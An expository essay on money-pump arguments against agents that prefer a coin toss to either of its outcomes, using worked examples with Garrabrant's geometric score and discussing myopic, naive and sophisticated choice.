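# Money pumps against agents that prefer a coin flip to either of its outcomes

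## Preferring a coin flip to either of its outcomes

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It implies that an agent should never strictly prefer a coin toss between two options to having the better option outright. Many people do have such preferences, usually because they care about fairness. A parent with one treat and two children may want to toss a coin for it, and so may a couple who cannot agree on where to live. An agent has a preference for mixtures if it strictly prefers some random choice between two options to each of the options.

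The best-known objection to this preference is that it can cost the agent money. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds one of the two options it ranked below the toss, so somebody can charge it for another toss. Decision theorists call such schemes money pumps. They disagree about which agents are vulnerable to them and whether an agent that gets exploited has made a mistake.

### Lotteries and the independence axiom

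A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. A mixture is a lottery that uses a chance device, such as a coin, to select one of two or more options, which may themselves be lotteries. A mixture that yields A with probability p and B otherwise is usually written pA + (1 − p)B. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, read this as a two-stage process, with the toss first and then the lottery it selected. Most of the theory assumes that the agent cares only about the final probabilities, not the number of stages.

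An expected utility maximiser assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility. Two lines show that it never strictly prefers a mixture to both components:

U(pA + (1 − p)B) = pU(A) + (1 − p)U(B)

pU(A) + (1 − p)U(B) ≤ the larger of U(A) and U(B)

An agent that maximizes expected utility values a coin flip at the average of the two outcomes' utilities. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the agent never prefers the flip to both outcomes. It is indifferent between the flip and the better outcome only when it values both outcomes equally.

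The relevant assumption is independence, one of the four axioms from which expected utility theory follows. Gustafsson (2022) defends each of them in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity means that its preferences do not form cycles. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it determines a choice. Independence means that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two options does not change which one the agent prefers. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above zero.

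The case for independence starts from the fact that someone who flips a coin between A and C gets only one of them. Epstein and Segal contrast this with a dinner, where someone indifferent between a bottle of red wine and a steak may well prefer some of each, because the wine goes with the steak. Since the coin flip never gives both prizes together, it is hard to see how having C on one side of the coin could make A any better or worse on the other.

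Economists have also studied rules weaker than independence. One is betweenness, under which an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between them and any mixture of them. *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1991) splits betweenness into two halves. Preferences are quasi-convex if a mixture is never better than the better of the options mixed, and quasi-concave if a mixture is never worse than the worse of them. Under mild background assumptions, an agent that satisfies both halves satisfies betweenness. A preference for mixtures is a failure of quasi-convexity, so it violates betweenness as well as independence. This makes it a larger departure from the standard theory than many of the alternatives economists have proposed.

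Real people violate betweenness in both directions. Chew and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment by Coombs and Huang with a 45 per cent rate of violations, of which 59 per cent favoured randomising and 41 per cent went against it. *Violations of Betweenness and Choice Shifts* lists later experiments on each side, along with a 1989 study by Colin Camerer in which the direction varied with the kind of lottery. A preference for randomising is therefore common enough to need a theory, but an exploiter cannot assume that a stranger has it.

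### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob, a married couple, must choose between living in Atlanta and Boston. Alice wants Atlanta and Bob wants Boston. Neither can compensate the other for losing. The table below shows their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, with the couple's joint ranking in the last column.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Arithmetic mean | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.332 |
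| Boston | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| Fair coin | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.510 |

The geometric score is the geometric mean of the members' expected utilities. For two people with equal weight, that is the square root of the product. Atlanta scores √(0.92 × 0.12) = 0.332 and Boston scores √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.300. A fair coin flip between them gives Alice an expected utility of (0.92 + 0.10)/2 = 0.51 and Bob (0.12 + 0.90)/2 = 0.51, so the coin scores 0.51, well above either city.

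The couple and the scoring rule both come from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who in 2022 proposed a weaker standard of rationality than expected utility theory. On his definition, a preference ordering over lotteries is geometrically rational if there is some probability distribution over utility functions, each with values in a fixed interval, that reproduces the ordering in the following way. For each lottery, take its expected utility under every one of the utility functions. Then take the geometric mean of those expectations, with the distribution supplying the weights. The agent weakly prefers lottery M to lottery L exactly when M's result is at least as high as L's. With finitely many utility functions U₁, U₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1, the score of a lottery L is

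(expected U₁ under L)^w₁ × (expected U₂ under L)^w₂ × …

An ordinary expected utility maximiser is the special case in which one utility function has all the weight. For Alice and Bob, there are two functions, each with a weight of one half. Garrabrant thinks one person may reasonably treat their own conflicting wants the same way.

The rule prefers the toss only because it considers each person's prospects before the coin lands, averaging over the coin first and over the people second. If it instead scored each city first and then averaged over the coin, the toss would score (0.332 + 0.300)/2 = 0.316, which lies between the two cities' scores, as expected utility theory requires.

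Multiplying out the coin's score shows where the extra value comes from. Before the square root, the score is

¼ × (0.1104 + 0.0900 + 0.8280 + 0.0120) = 0.2601

The first two terms are the products for Atlanta and for Boston. The third, about four fifths of the total, is Alice's utility in Atlanta times Bob's utility in Boston. A defender of independence will object that the couple is giving itself credit for two successes that cannot happen together. A defender of the score can answer that Alice and Bob both have a chance of success before the toss, and that fairness is about chances.

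The couple violates independence. They prefer Atlanta to Boston. Giving each option a half chance of being replaced by Atlanta turns the first into Atlanta for certain, still valued at 0.332, and the second into the fair coin, valued at 0.51, so their preference reverses. This violates even the weakest version of independence that Gustafsson distinguishes, which requires only that mixing in a common prospect not reverse a strict preference.

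Betweenness fails too, but showing this requires two lotteries that tie. A certainty of Atlanta scores 0.332, the same as a coin that yields Atlanta about 3.2 per cent of the time and Boston otherwise. Every coin that gives Atlanta a probability between those two scores higher. The best gives Atlanta a probability of about 51.6 per cent, but its score of 0.5102 is only negligibly higher than the fair coin's.

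The couple prefers the coin only when each city is bad enough for one of them, not whenever they disagree. If Atlanta were worth 0.60 to Alice and 0.50 to Bob, and Boston 0.50 to Alice and 0.52 to Bob, they would still want different cities. But the scores would be 0.548 for Atlanta, 0.510 for Boston and 0.530 for the coin, so the couple would move to Atlanta. Because the result depends on how bad each option is, the zero point of each scale matters. Doubling all of Alice's utilities would leave the couple's ranking unchanged, but adding a constant to them might change it.

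An exploiter needs only a party that accepts and refuses offers according to the score. Whether a couple has preferences or only a procedure for settling disputes therefore makes little difference to whether it can be exploited.

### Where such preferences arise

The classic case is older than the geometric score. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He assumed that individuals and society all satisfy the expected utility axioms, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying independence to society. In his example, as Epstein and Segal present it, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It is indifferent between giving the good to the first citizen, written (1, 0), and giving it to the second, written (0, 1). By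 independence, it must then be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the good to the first citizen. Many people would say that the toss is better, because it gives both citizens a fair chance. The geometric score also strongly favors the toss, at 0.5 compared with 0 for each allocation.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) trace the disagreement to how each option's result is described. If the description includes only who ends up with the good, the toss yields (0, 1) on heads and (1, 0) on tails. The government is indifferent between those results, so it has no reason to value the toss. If the description gives each person's chances instead, the toss yields (½, ½) however the coin lands, and neither direct allocation does. They suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that a half chance of the good is worth more than half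 as much as getting it for certain. This explains the preference only to someone who accepts that a chance has some value of its own, even for the person who loses the toss.

Harsanyi disagreed, replying in 1975 that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal side with Diamond. They drop independence for society, keep the other assumptions, and add two conditions. First, when two lotteries tie socially but some individuals strictly prefer one and some the other, an even toss between them must be strictly better than either. Second, when two lotteries tie, swapping their odds in a mixture must make no difference. Together with the remaining assumptions, these conditions imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of individual utilities that favours mixtures. The product of two people's expected utilities is such a function,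 and Chew and colleagues list it among their examples of quadratic utility. Since taking a square root does not change a ranking, Alice and Bob's score belongs to a family that economists had characterised three decades before Garrabrant. With three or more members, the product is no longer quadratic, so it falls outside this family.

The example of the parent with one treat comes from the economist Mark Machina, whose *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) is a standard reference on choice over time without expected utility. In Schwarz's version, in *Risk*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, a mother can give the treat to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben, or toss a coin to decide. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben over giving it to Abbie, and she prefers the toss to both. No assignment of utilities to "Abbie gets the treat"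 and "Ben gets the treat" makes these preferences fit expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks it absurd to call her irrational for valuing fairness, and points out that one can often restore the theory by describing the outcomes more fully, so that a treat won in a fair toss differs from a treat received as a gift. Her case is closer than Diamond's to that of Alice and Bob, because she has a preference about who gets the treat and would still rather toss.

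Bargaining, like fairness, can lead to such preferences, as Dai (2008) showed in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a mailing-list post. He imagined two AIs, one of which wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if, for instance, they fought a ruinous war or converted half the universe each. They would do better to merge into a single agent. But if that agent maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal had the higher chance of success, even if the margin were tiny. The AI with the less promising goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both would agree only to a successor that gives each goal a chance close to one half. To prefer doing so, the successor would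 have to value an even chance of either goal above the certainty of either one, which no expected utility maximiser can do. Dai concluded that the standard notion of rationality is inadequate for agents that represent groups.

The two AIs could avoid this by tossing the coin *before* they merge and then building an ordinary maximiser for the winner's goal. The new agent would have no preference for mixtures that anyone could exploit. A couple can't do this, because the same two people are still there after the toss.

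In all these cases, nobody can usefully split what is at stake. The treat and Diamond's good are indivisible, a couple can live in only one city, and the 60 per cent threshold makes half a universe worthless to either AI. When division or compensation is possible, a fair-minded agent can often do better by sharing than by tossing a coin.

### Money pumps

An agent that prefers a coin toss to either of its outcomes has a problem once the coin lands. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe a decision-maker who plans to take X on heads and Y on tails, and who ranks the toss above both. After the toss, the agent seems to prefer tossing again, whichever way the coin landed, though Machina, for one, thought it could properly refuse to do so. They add that the dilemma looks worse if the agent also prefers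 X to Y, because then it would never willingly settle for Y. Alice and Bob are in this position. After heads they have Atlanta at 0.332, after tails they have Boston at 0.300, and in both cases a fresh toss still scores 0.51. If they act on those scores, they will pay something for the second toss.

Whether that payment amounts to a money pump depends on how strictly one uses the term. A money pump is a known sequence of offers in which an agent, following its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson insists that the agent must know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter may not rely on information about the future that the agent lacks. An exploiter who has already seen how the coin landed can take money from anybody, so the loss doesn't show that the agent's preferences are at fault.

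Gustafsson's opening story illustrates why the condition matters. A dean offers a new professor three contracts that differ in rank and salary. The professor prefers the second to the third, the third to the first, and the first to the second. Starting with the first contract, he pays $20 to swap it for the third, $20 more for the second, and another $20 to get the first one back. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less. But if he knows that all three offers are coming, he can see that accepting the second swap will lead him to accept the last one. So he makes only the first swap, paying $20 for a contract he prefers to the one he started with. The dean needs a different sequence of offers to exploit a professor who thinks ahead.

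A scheme can leave its victim worse off in every state, where a state is a complete specification of how every chance event turns out, or it can merely worsen the distribution of outcomes. Suppose that Alice and Bob begin with a free toss, Atlanta on heads and Boston on tails. If a scheme leaves them with the result of that toss, less $10, they have lost in every state, because they live where they would have lived anyway and have $10 less. If it leaves them with the result of a second toss, less $10, they have a worse distribution of outcomes, because the chances of each city are still even and they have $10 less. But they have not lost in every state. One time in four, the first coin lands tails and the second heads, so they live in Atlanta with $10 less when they would otherwise have lived in Boston. If the fee is small, they prefer Atlanta with $10 less to Boston. Gustafsson constructs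 his pump against violations of independence so that the loss occurs in every state, by making both of its chance events depend on the same underlying event. A scheme that only worsens the distribution is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the agent can point to states in which it came out ahead.

How well an agent resists money pumps depends on how it makes a series of choices. A myopic agent judges each offer as if it were the last. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them by backward induction, working out the final choice first and then reasoning back to the present one. A resolute agent carries out its original plan even when it would have chosen differently without one.

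Most money-pump arguments portray both the myopic and the sophisticated agent as accepting the separability of decision trees, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Economists call this consequentialism. For Alice and Bob, it means that after tails they must weigh Boston against whatever is now on offer, without regard to the lost chance of Atlanta. A resolute couple rejects separability and moves to Boston because the coin landed tails. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists hold that rationality requires sophistication, so a scheme that works only on myopic agents will not persuade these theorists that the preference itself is at fault.

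## Exploiting an agent that does not look ahead

A myopic agent accepts any offer that improves on what it currently holds. Somebody can exploit it by arranging a series of such offers that leads back to the starting point and collecting a fee along the way. This is easy to arrange if the agent prefers a mixture to each of its outcomes.

Economists first studied myopic choice in people whose tastes change. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* traces the subject to a 1956 paper by Robert Strotz about a consumer who plans his spending and later departs from the plan. In an example by Peter Hammond, a person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, and would rather never start than become an addict. If he is myopic, he starts, intending to stop. When the time comes to stop, he is addicted and prefers to go on, so he gets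 the outcome he originally ranked last. Alice and Bob can go wrong in a similar way even though their tastes don't change. They use the same geometric score before and after the toss, and the toss changes only which options remain.

### Paying for a toss, then paying to undo it

Suppose Alice and Bob already have Atlanta. An exploiter offers to replace it with a fair coin toss between Atlanta and Boston, for a fee that lowers each person's utility by 0.02 wherever they end up living. If the coin lands on Boston, he offers to give them Atlanta back for a second fee that lowers each person's utility by another 0.01.

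| What the couple holds | Alice | Bob | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, before any trade | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.332 |
| The toss, less 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.490 |
| Atlanta, less 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| Boston, less 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.265 |
| Atlanta, less 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.283 |

The couple buys the toss because it scores 0.490, while keeping Atlanta scores 0.332. Half the time the coin lands on Atlanta, so they have what they started with, less 0.02 each, and the exploiter makes no further offer. The other half of the time it lands on Boston. Alice, now at 0.08, wants to reopen the choice, but Bob, at 0.88, does not. As a couple, they score 0.283 for Atlanta less 0.03 and 0.265 for Boston less 0.02, so they pay again and move to Atlanta.

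They live in Atlanta whichever way the coin lands, and each of them has lost 0.02 or 0.03. If they had refused both offers, they would have lived there without losing anything. The exploiter did not need to predict the coin, because it could wait for the result and make a second offer only if necessary.

The scheme relies on the couple's ranking of the two cities as well as on its liking for the toss. The couple will not willingly stay in Boston, which is the worse form of the dilemma that Dekel and colleagues described, and the exploiter charges it to leave. Boston gives Alice 0.10 and her partner 0.90, while Atlanta gives Alice 0.92 and her partner 0.12. The score ignores who has which utility, so Atlanta is worth exactly 0.02 per person more than Boston, and the couple will return to Atlanta only for a fee below that. On the scores alone, the couple would pay much more for the toss, almost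 0.18 each, although any fee above 0.10 would push Alice's utility in Boston below the bottom of the scale.

A couple that ranked options by the arithmetic mean would refuse the first offer, because it would value Atlanta at 0.52 and the toss at 0.51 even before the fee.

Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a similar case with three people and one indivisible good. A benevolent decision-maker can give the good to the first person, or toss a coin to decide which of the other two gets it, slightly damaged. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. Once the coin has landed, though, there are no chances left to equalise, and it seems wasteful to give someone a damaged good when the first person could have it intact. If she then gives it to the first person, she abandons her plan, which Bradley and Stefánsson call myopic. She has lost nothing yet, because the good is damaged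 only if one of the other two gets it. But an exploiter who charged her before the toss would have sold her a toss whose result she was going to ignore, as happens to Alice and Bob when the coin lands on Boston.

### Selling another toss

In the scheme above, the exploiter leaves as soon as the coin lands on Atlanta, but he could do better by staying. Bob now has a utility of 0.10 and would like another toss. For the couple, a second toss for another 0.02 scores 0.470, while keeping Atlanta scores 0.300. Bradley and Stefánsson note the frequently raised puzzle of why the couple should not simply toss again.

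Suppose the exploiter sells a new toss after every Atlanta result. When the coin first lands on Boston, he sells Atlanta back for 0.01 and stops. The table gives the couple's scores for each toss, given that all earlier tosses landed on Atlanta.

| Toss | Total paid for tosses | Atlanta, before this toss | The toss, after its fee | Boston, if the coin lands there | Atlanta, bought back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
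| 1 | 0.02 | 0.332 | 0.490 | 0.265 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.300 | 0.470 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.265 | 0.450 | 0.183 | 0.206 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.227 | 0.430 | 0.128 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.183 | 0.410 | 0.000 | 0.090 |

In every row, the couple prefers the coin toss to keeping Atlanta, and prefers buying Atlanta back to staying in Boston. So it accepts every offer and always ends up in Atlanta with less than it started with.

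The couple's preference for the toss grows stronger as the fees mount. The first toss improves its score by 0.158 and the fifth by 0.227. This happens because each fee brings Bob's utility in Atlanta closer to zero, and a utility near zero lowers the geometric score sharply. The effect is specific to the geometric score, and other preferences for mixtures need not have it.

The exploiter has to stop after the fifth toss, because a sixth fee would take Alice's utility in Boston to −0.02, and the score only ranks options whose utilities lie on the scale. The chance of reaching this limit is 1 in 32, since the coin must land on Atlanta five times in a row. On average the couple buys 1.94 tosses and loses about 0.048 each, nearly twice the average of 0.025 in the scheme with a single toss. The exploiter could also carry on after a Boston result, because once the couple has bought Atlanta back,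 it would pay for another toss. He could then continue until he had taken about 0.1 from each of them. If the fees were in dollars, the equivalent limit would be reached when the couple ran out of money or began to need it more than it wanted the toss.

Selling further tosses also helps against a couple that starts in Boston. A single toss is not enough, because if it lands on Atlanta, the couple has the city it prefers and will not pay to go back: Boston less 0.03 would score 0.247, against 0.300 for staying in Atlanta. But the couple would still pay for another toss, so the exploiter can sell only tosses until one lands on Boston and then leave. The couple is then back where it started, with less money. This fails only in the 1 case in 32 in which the fees reach the bottom of the scale before Boston comes up.

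### The same scheme in money

The example is easier to follow if the fee is in dollars rather than utility. Suppose an agent values each of two lotteries, F and G, at $100, meaning that it is indifferent between either lottery and $100 in cash. It values an even mixture of the two at $110. It starts with $105 in cash.

The exploiter offers the mixture in exchange for the $105, and the agent accepts because it values the mixture at $110. They toss the coin, which selects F or G, and the agent now holds a lottery it values at $100. Before anyone draws a prize, the exploiter offers to buy the lottery for $101, and the agent accepts again. The agent has gone from $105 to $101 through two trades that it regarded as improvements.

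The agent has lost a certain $4 to the exploiter. He owed the agent a lottery only between the toss and the second trade, and he can cancel it afterwards, so what F and G would have paid doesn't matter to him. His only risk is that the agent will refuse to sell, which would leave him to pay whatever the lottery yields. With prices closer to the agent's limits he could take almost $10, because the agent would pay anything under $110 for the mixture and accept anything over $100 for whichever lottery the toss selects.

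Alice and Bob could have these valuations themselves. Suppose F gives Alice a voucher worth $156 and Bob one worth $64, G does the reverse, and neither can use or sell the other's voucher. The geometric mean of 156 and 64 is 99.9, so if their utilities are proportional to dollars, the couple regards either pair of vouchers as about as good as $100 apiece. A coin toss between F and G gives each an expected $110. The scheme then takes them from $105 to $101 apiece.

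The agent does not have to value the two lotteries equally. If it valued G at $96 and still valued the mixture at $110, the exploiter could pay $101 for F or $97 for G, and the agent would lose $4 or $8. This example is an instance of a theorem in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* (Green 1987), which covers every preference for a mixture of lotteries over each of the lotteries in it, when the prizes are sums of money.

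People make book against themselves when they accept a set of bets that loses money however events turn out. According to Green, the claim that people who violate independence do this is widely quoted "but apparently never actually put forth in written form". Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, nevertheless cite eight works for it, including Green's and books by Harry Markowitz and Howard Raiffa. Lotito credits Raiffa (1968) with the first illustration of how people who violate independence come to depart from their own plans, but also points to Markowitz's 1959 discussion. Raiffa used the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which most people violate independence.

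### The job in California

In Garrabrant's own example against the independence axiom, the uncertainty comes from a job application instead of a coin. Alice and Bob are again choosing between Atlanta and Boston, and they would choose Boston if those were the only possibilities. But Bob has applied for a job in California that he wants very much, and they think he has an 80 per cent chance of getting it. If he gets it, they will move there, which Alice would like about as much as Boston. They decide that if he doesn't get it, they will move to Atlanta, because the chance of California is already so good for Bob.

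Garrabrant gives no utilities, but those below fit his story. They are separate from those in the earlier example, where the couple preferred Atlanta to Boston.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.346 |
| California | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.447 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.479 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.429 |

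In the fourth row, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28, and Bob's is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.82. The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers the plan with Atlanta as the fallback to the plan with Boston as the fallback. The plans only add the same 80 per cent chance of California to each option, so the couple violates independence.

The preference reverses because the score depends on proportional changes in utility. In a straight choice, moving from Boston to Atlanta triples Alice's utility but cuts Bob's to a sixth, which halves the product. When California is also a possible outcome, changing the fallback from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's expected utility by 40 per cent and lowers Bob's by only 11 per cent, so the product rises.

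An exploiter can wait until the couple has chosen Atlanta as its fallback and Bob has heard that he did not get the job, then offer the couple Boston for a penny. A myopic couple compares 0.346 for Boston with 0.245 for Atlanta and pays. It ends up in Boston with a penny less, although it could have chosen Boston as the fallback for free. Garrabrant raises this objection himself and replies that the couple would decline the offer.

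The scheme so far makes money only one time in five, because the couple pays nothing if Bob gets the job. The exploiter can make money every time by also charging a penny at the start. Suppose the couple begins with Boston as its fallback and has to pay to change it to Atlanta. For illustration, suppose also that each payment lowers both partners' utility by 0.01. The Atlanta plan scores 0.468 after the first payment, still better than the Boston plan's 0.429, so the couple pays. If the job then falls through, Atlanta scores 0.230 after one payment and Boston 0.323 after two, so the couple pays again. It ends up either in California having paid once or in Boston having paid twice. Under its original plan, it would have lived in the same place in each case and paid nothing.

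This arrangement follows Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* (2008). The victim prefers a certain $24,000 to a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, but also prefers a 33 per cent chance of $27,000 to a 34 per cent chance of $24,000. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, the position of a switch at five past twelve determines whether the victim gets the certain sum or the gamble. The switch starts on the certain sum. Before noon, this setting gives the victim a 34 per cent chance of $24,000, so the victim pays a penny to turn the switch to the gamble. If the die shows 34 or less, the victim now prefers the certain sum and pays a second penny to turn the switch back. Someone can have these preferences and never want to toss a coin between two options, so schemes of this type can also exploit agents that have no preference for mixtures.

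But with the utilities above, Alice and Bob do have such a preference. They value the plan with Atlanta as the fallback at 0.479 and California for certain at only 0.447. So if Bob gets the job, a myopic couple would pay to exchange it for a new 80 per cent chance of it, with Atlanta otherwise. The exploiter can therefore sell them something whether or not Bob gets the job.

### Weak and strong money pumps

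The dean could return the professor to his original contract through trades alone, and could begin again at once. With Alice and Bob, however, a coin has to land or an employer has to decide between one trade and the next. *Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009) defines two kinds of pump to mark this difference. A strong money pump returns both parties to exactly their starting positions, with no lottery resolved in the meantime. A weak money pump returns the agent to the position it would have been in if it had never traded, and lotteries may be resolved along the way.

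Armstrong connects strong and weak money pumps to different axioms. Given completeness and continuity, an agent with stable preferences is vulnerable to strong pumps exactly when its preferences are intransitive. If its preferences are also transitive, it is vulnerable to weak pumps exactly when it violates independence.

The argument for weak pumps uses a restatement of independence. If A ≤ B and C ≤ D, where ≤ means "no better than", the axiom rules out preferring pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)D. Suppose an agent violates the axiom and holds pB + (1 − p)D. Before the draw, the exploiter offers a binding contract to exchange B for A, or D for C, depending on which comes up. The agent prefers the mixture of A and C, so it signs. After the draw, it holds A or C, and the exploiter offers B or D in return. Since A ≤ B and C ≤ D, the agent is willing to trade back. It ends up with what the draw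 would have given it anyway, minus whatever the exploiter has charged.

The pump against Alice and Bob in Atlanta is a special case in which p is one half, A is Atlanta, C is Boston, and B and D are both Atlanta. The couple prefers the toss to Atlanta for certain, although one side of the toss is only as good as Atlanta and the other is worse. In the dollar version, A is F, C is G, and B and D are both $101 in cash.

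Conversely, an agent that satisfies independence is safe from weak pumps. If it trades one mixture for a better one, at least one possible draw must leave it with something strictly better than it would otherwise have had. If that draw occurs, the agent will not trade back, even for free.

Armstrong allows trades between options that the agent regards as equally good, and notes that an exploiter can add a trinket to make such a trade attractive and recover the trinket later. The exploiter needs this trick against an agent like Diamond's government, which is indifferent between giving the good to the first citizen and giving it to the second. If the government buys a toss and the second citizen wins, it would pay nothing to restore the original allocation. But the exploiter can induce it to switch back by returning a small part of the fee for the toss, and keep the rest.

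Armstrong regards weak pumps as less dangerous than strong ones, because the exploiter can collect only once for each set-up and may have to wait for another. That is true of the California case, since Bob is unlikely to apply for such a job every week. This limit matters less when the exploiter supplies the uncertainty himself. The pump that sells repeated tosses is weak by his definition, because a coin lands between trades, but the exploiter can offer another toss immediately.

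### When the schemes fail

An exploiter who sells Alice and Bob one toss and then stops has not pumped them, even though they end up worse off by their own ranking whichever way the coin lands. They gave up Atlanta at a score of 0.332 and now have either Atlanta at 0.300 or Boston at 0.265. But if the coin landed on Boston, Bob's utility rose from 0.12 to 0.88, and the couple paid for a chance of that gain, which they could not get for free. Any agent that prefers a toss to both of its outcomes will rank the outcome it gets below the toss it paid for, so the fall in score follows from the preference itself. To show that the couple has wasted something, the exploiter has to bring them back to Atlanta in both cases, as the second trade does.

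An agent can also be exploited when it knows about the second trade in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson separates myopic choice from naive choice, two terms that Lotito treats as equivalent. A naive agent looks at all the plans open to it and starts on the best one, without asking whether it will carry the plan through. If Alice and Bob are naive and know about both offers, they see three plans. They can keep Atlanta, which scores 0.332. They can buy the toss and accept the result, which scores 0.490. Or they can buy the toss and pay to undo a Boston result, which amounts to Atlanta less an average of 0.025 and scores 0.292. They buy the toss, intending to accept the result. But if the coin lands on Boston, their best plan is then to pay 0.01 for Atlanta. They end up following the worst of the three original plans, even though they knew about it from the start.

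The couple has to predict its own behaviour to escape the pump. If it knows that it would pay to leave Boston, it can see that buying the toss means getting Atlanta less 0.02 or 0.03. Buying scores 0.292 and refusing scores 0.332, so it refuses. Likewise, the agent with $105 can see that it would end up with $101, so it keeps its cash. In the California case with two payments, the couple would foresee ending up with a prospect that scores 0.413 and would keep its original plan, which scores 0.429. Armstrong accepts this limit on his result. He writes that an agent that sees the pump coming can compensate for it and behave in such situations as if it satisfied independence.

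The prediction saves Alice and Bob their fees, but they stay in Atlanta, which is worth 0.332 to them, after turning down a toss worth 0.490. They would gladly have bought the toss from someone they could trust not to make a second offer.

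## Exploiting an agent that looks ahead

A couple that looks ahead can also defeat the longer scheme, in which the exploiter sells a new toss after every Atlanta result. The couple reasons backward from the fifth and last toss. That toss would lead to Atlanta with a little less money whichever way the coin landed, so the couple would refuse it. Knowing this, it would refuse the fourth toss for the same reason, and so on back to the first, so it stays in Atlanta and pays nothing.

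The scheme against a couple that starts in Boston fails less obviously. The exploiter sells tosses until one lands on Boston, then leaves. Suppose he also leaves if the couple refuses a toss. Alice and Bob want the first toss, but they consider what they would do if it landed on Atlanta. If they bought a second toss, they would keep buying until the coin landed on Boston or they had bought five in all. They would end up in Boston 15 times in 16, which scores only 0.273. Keeping Atlanta scores 0.300, so they would stop after one toss. They buy that toss for 0.02, which scores 0.490, and keep whichever city it lands on.

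In all these schemes, the exploiter collects a fee before tempting the couple, so a couple that foresees the temptation can refuse to pay. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson reverses the order by having the exploiter announce the temptation in advance and charge to remove it.

The professor with three contracts can be exploited even though he looks ahead. He holds the first contract, and he prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The dean announces that he will make up to three offers and stop once the professor accepts one. The opening offer is to keep the first contract for $20, the middle offer is to swap it for the second, and the last offer is to swap it for the third. The professor foresees that he would accept the last offer, because he prefers the third contract to the first. At the middle offer he would therefore be choosing between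 the second contract and the third, and he would take the second. So at the opening offer he is choosing between the first contract with $20 less and the second contract. He prefers the first even at that price, so he pays $20 to keep a contract he already has.

### Paying to lock the result

Suppose Alice and Bob have a free coin toss that gives them Atlanta on heads and Boston on tails. They know that if it lands on tails, they can swap Boston for Atlanta for free. Before the toss, an exploiter offers to make the result final for a fee that lowers each person's utility by 0.05.

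| What the couple does | Heads | Tails | Score before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the lock and accepts Boston | Atlanta | Boston | 0.510 |
| Refuses the lock and swaps Boston for Atlanta | Atlanta | Atlanta | 0.332 |
| Pays for the lock | Atlanta, less 0.05 | Boston, less 0.05 | 0.460 |

The couple would most like to refuse the lock and accept Boston if the coin lands tails. But it knows that after tails it would swap Boston for Atlanta, because Atlanta scores 0.332 and Boston 0.300. Without the lock, it would end up in Atlanta however the coin landed. The couple therefore pays for the lock, since it expects 0.460 with the lock and 0.332 without it.

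The couple ends up in the city the coin selected, with 0.05 less for each partner. If it had refused both offers, it would have lived in the same city and kept the 0.05, whichever way the coin landed. The exploiter never has to supply the swap, because the couple gives up the 0.05 to prevent that offer.

The locked toss scores 0.51 minus the fee, so on the scores alone the couple would pay any fee below 0.51 − 0.332, or about 0.178 each. As before, a fee above 0.10 would push Alice's utility in Boston below zero, where the score no longer applies. At a fee of 0.10, the locked toss still scores 0.410, well above Atlanta. Charging for the swap back to Atlanta would make the lock even more attractive. If the swap cost 0.01, the couple would still accept it after tails, and the unlocked toss would score only 0.324.

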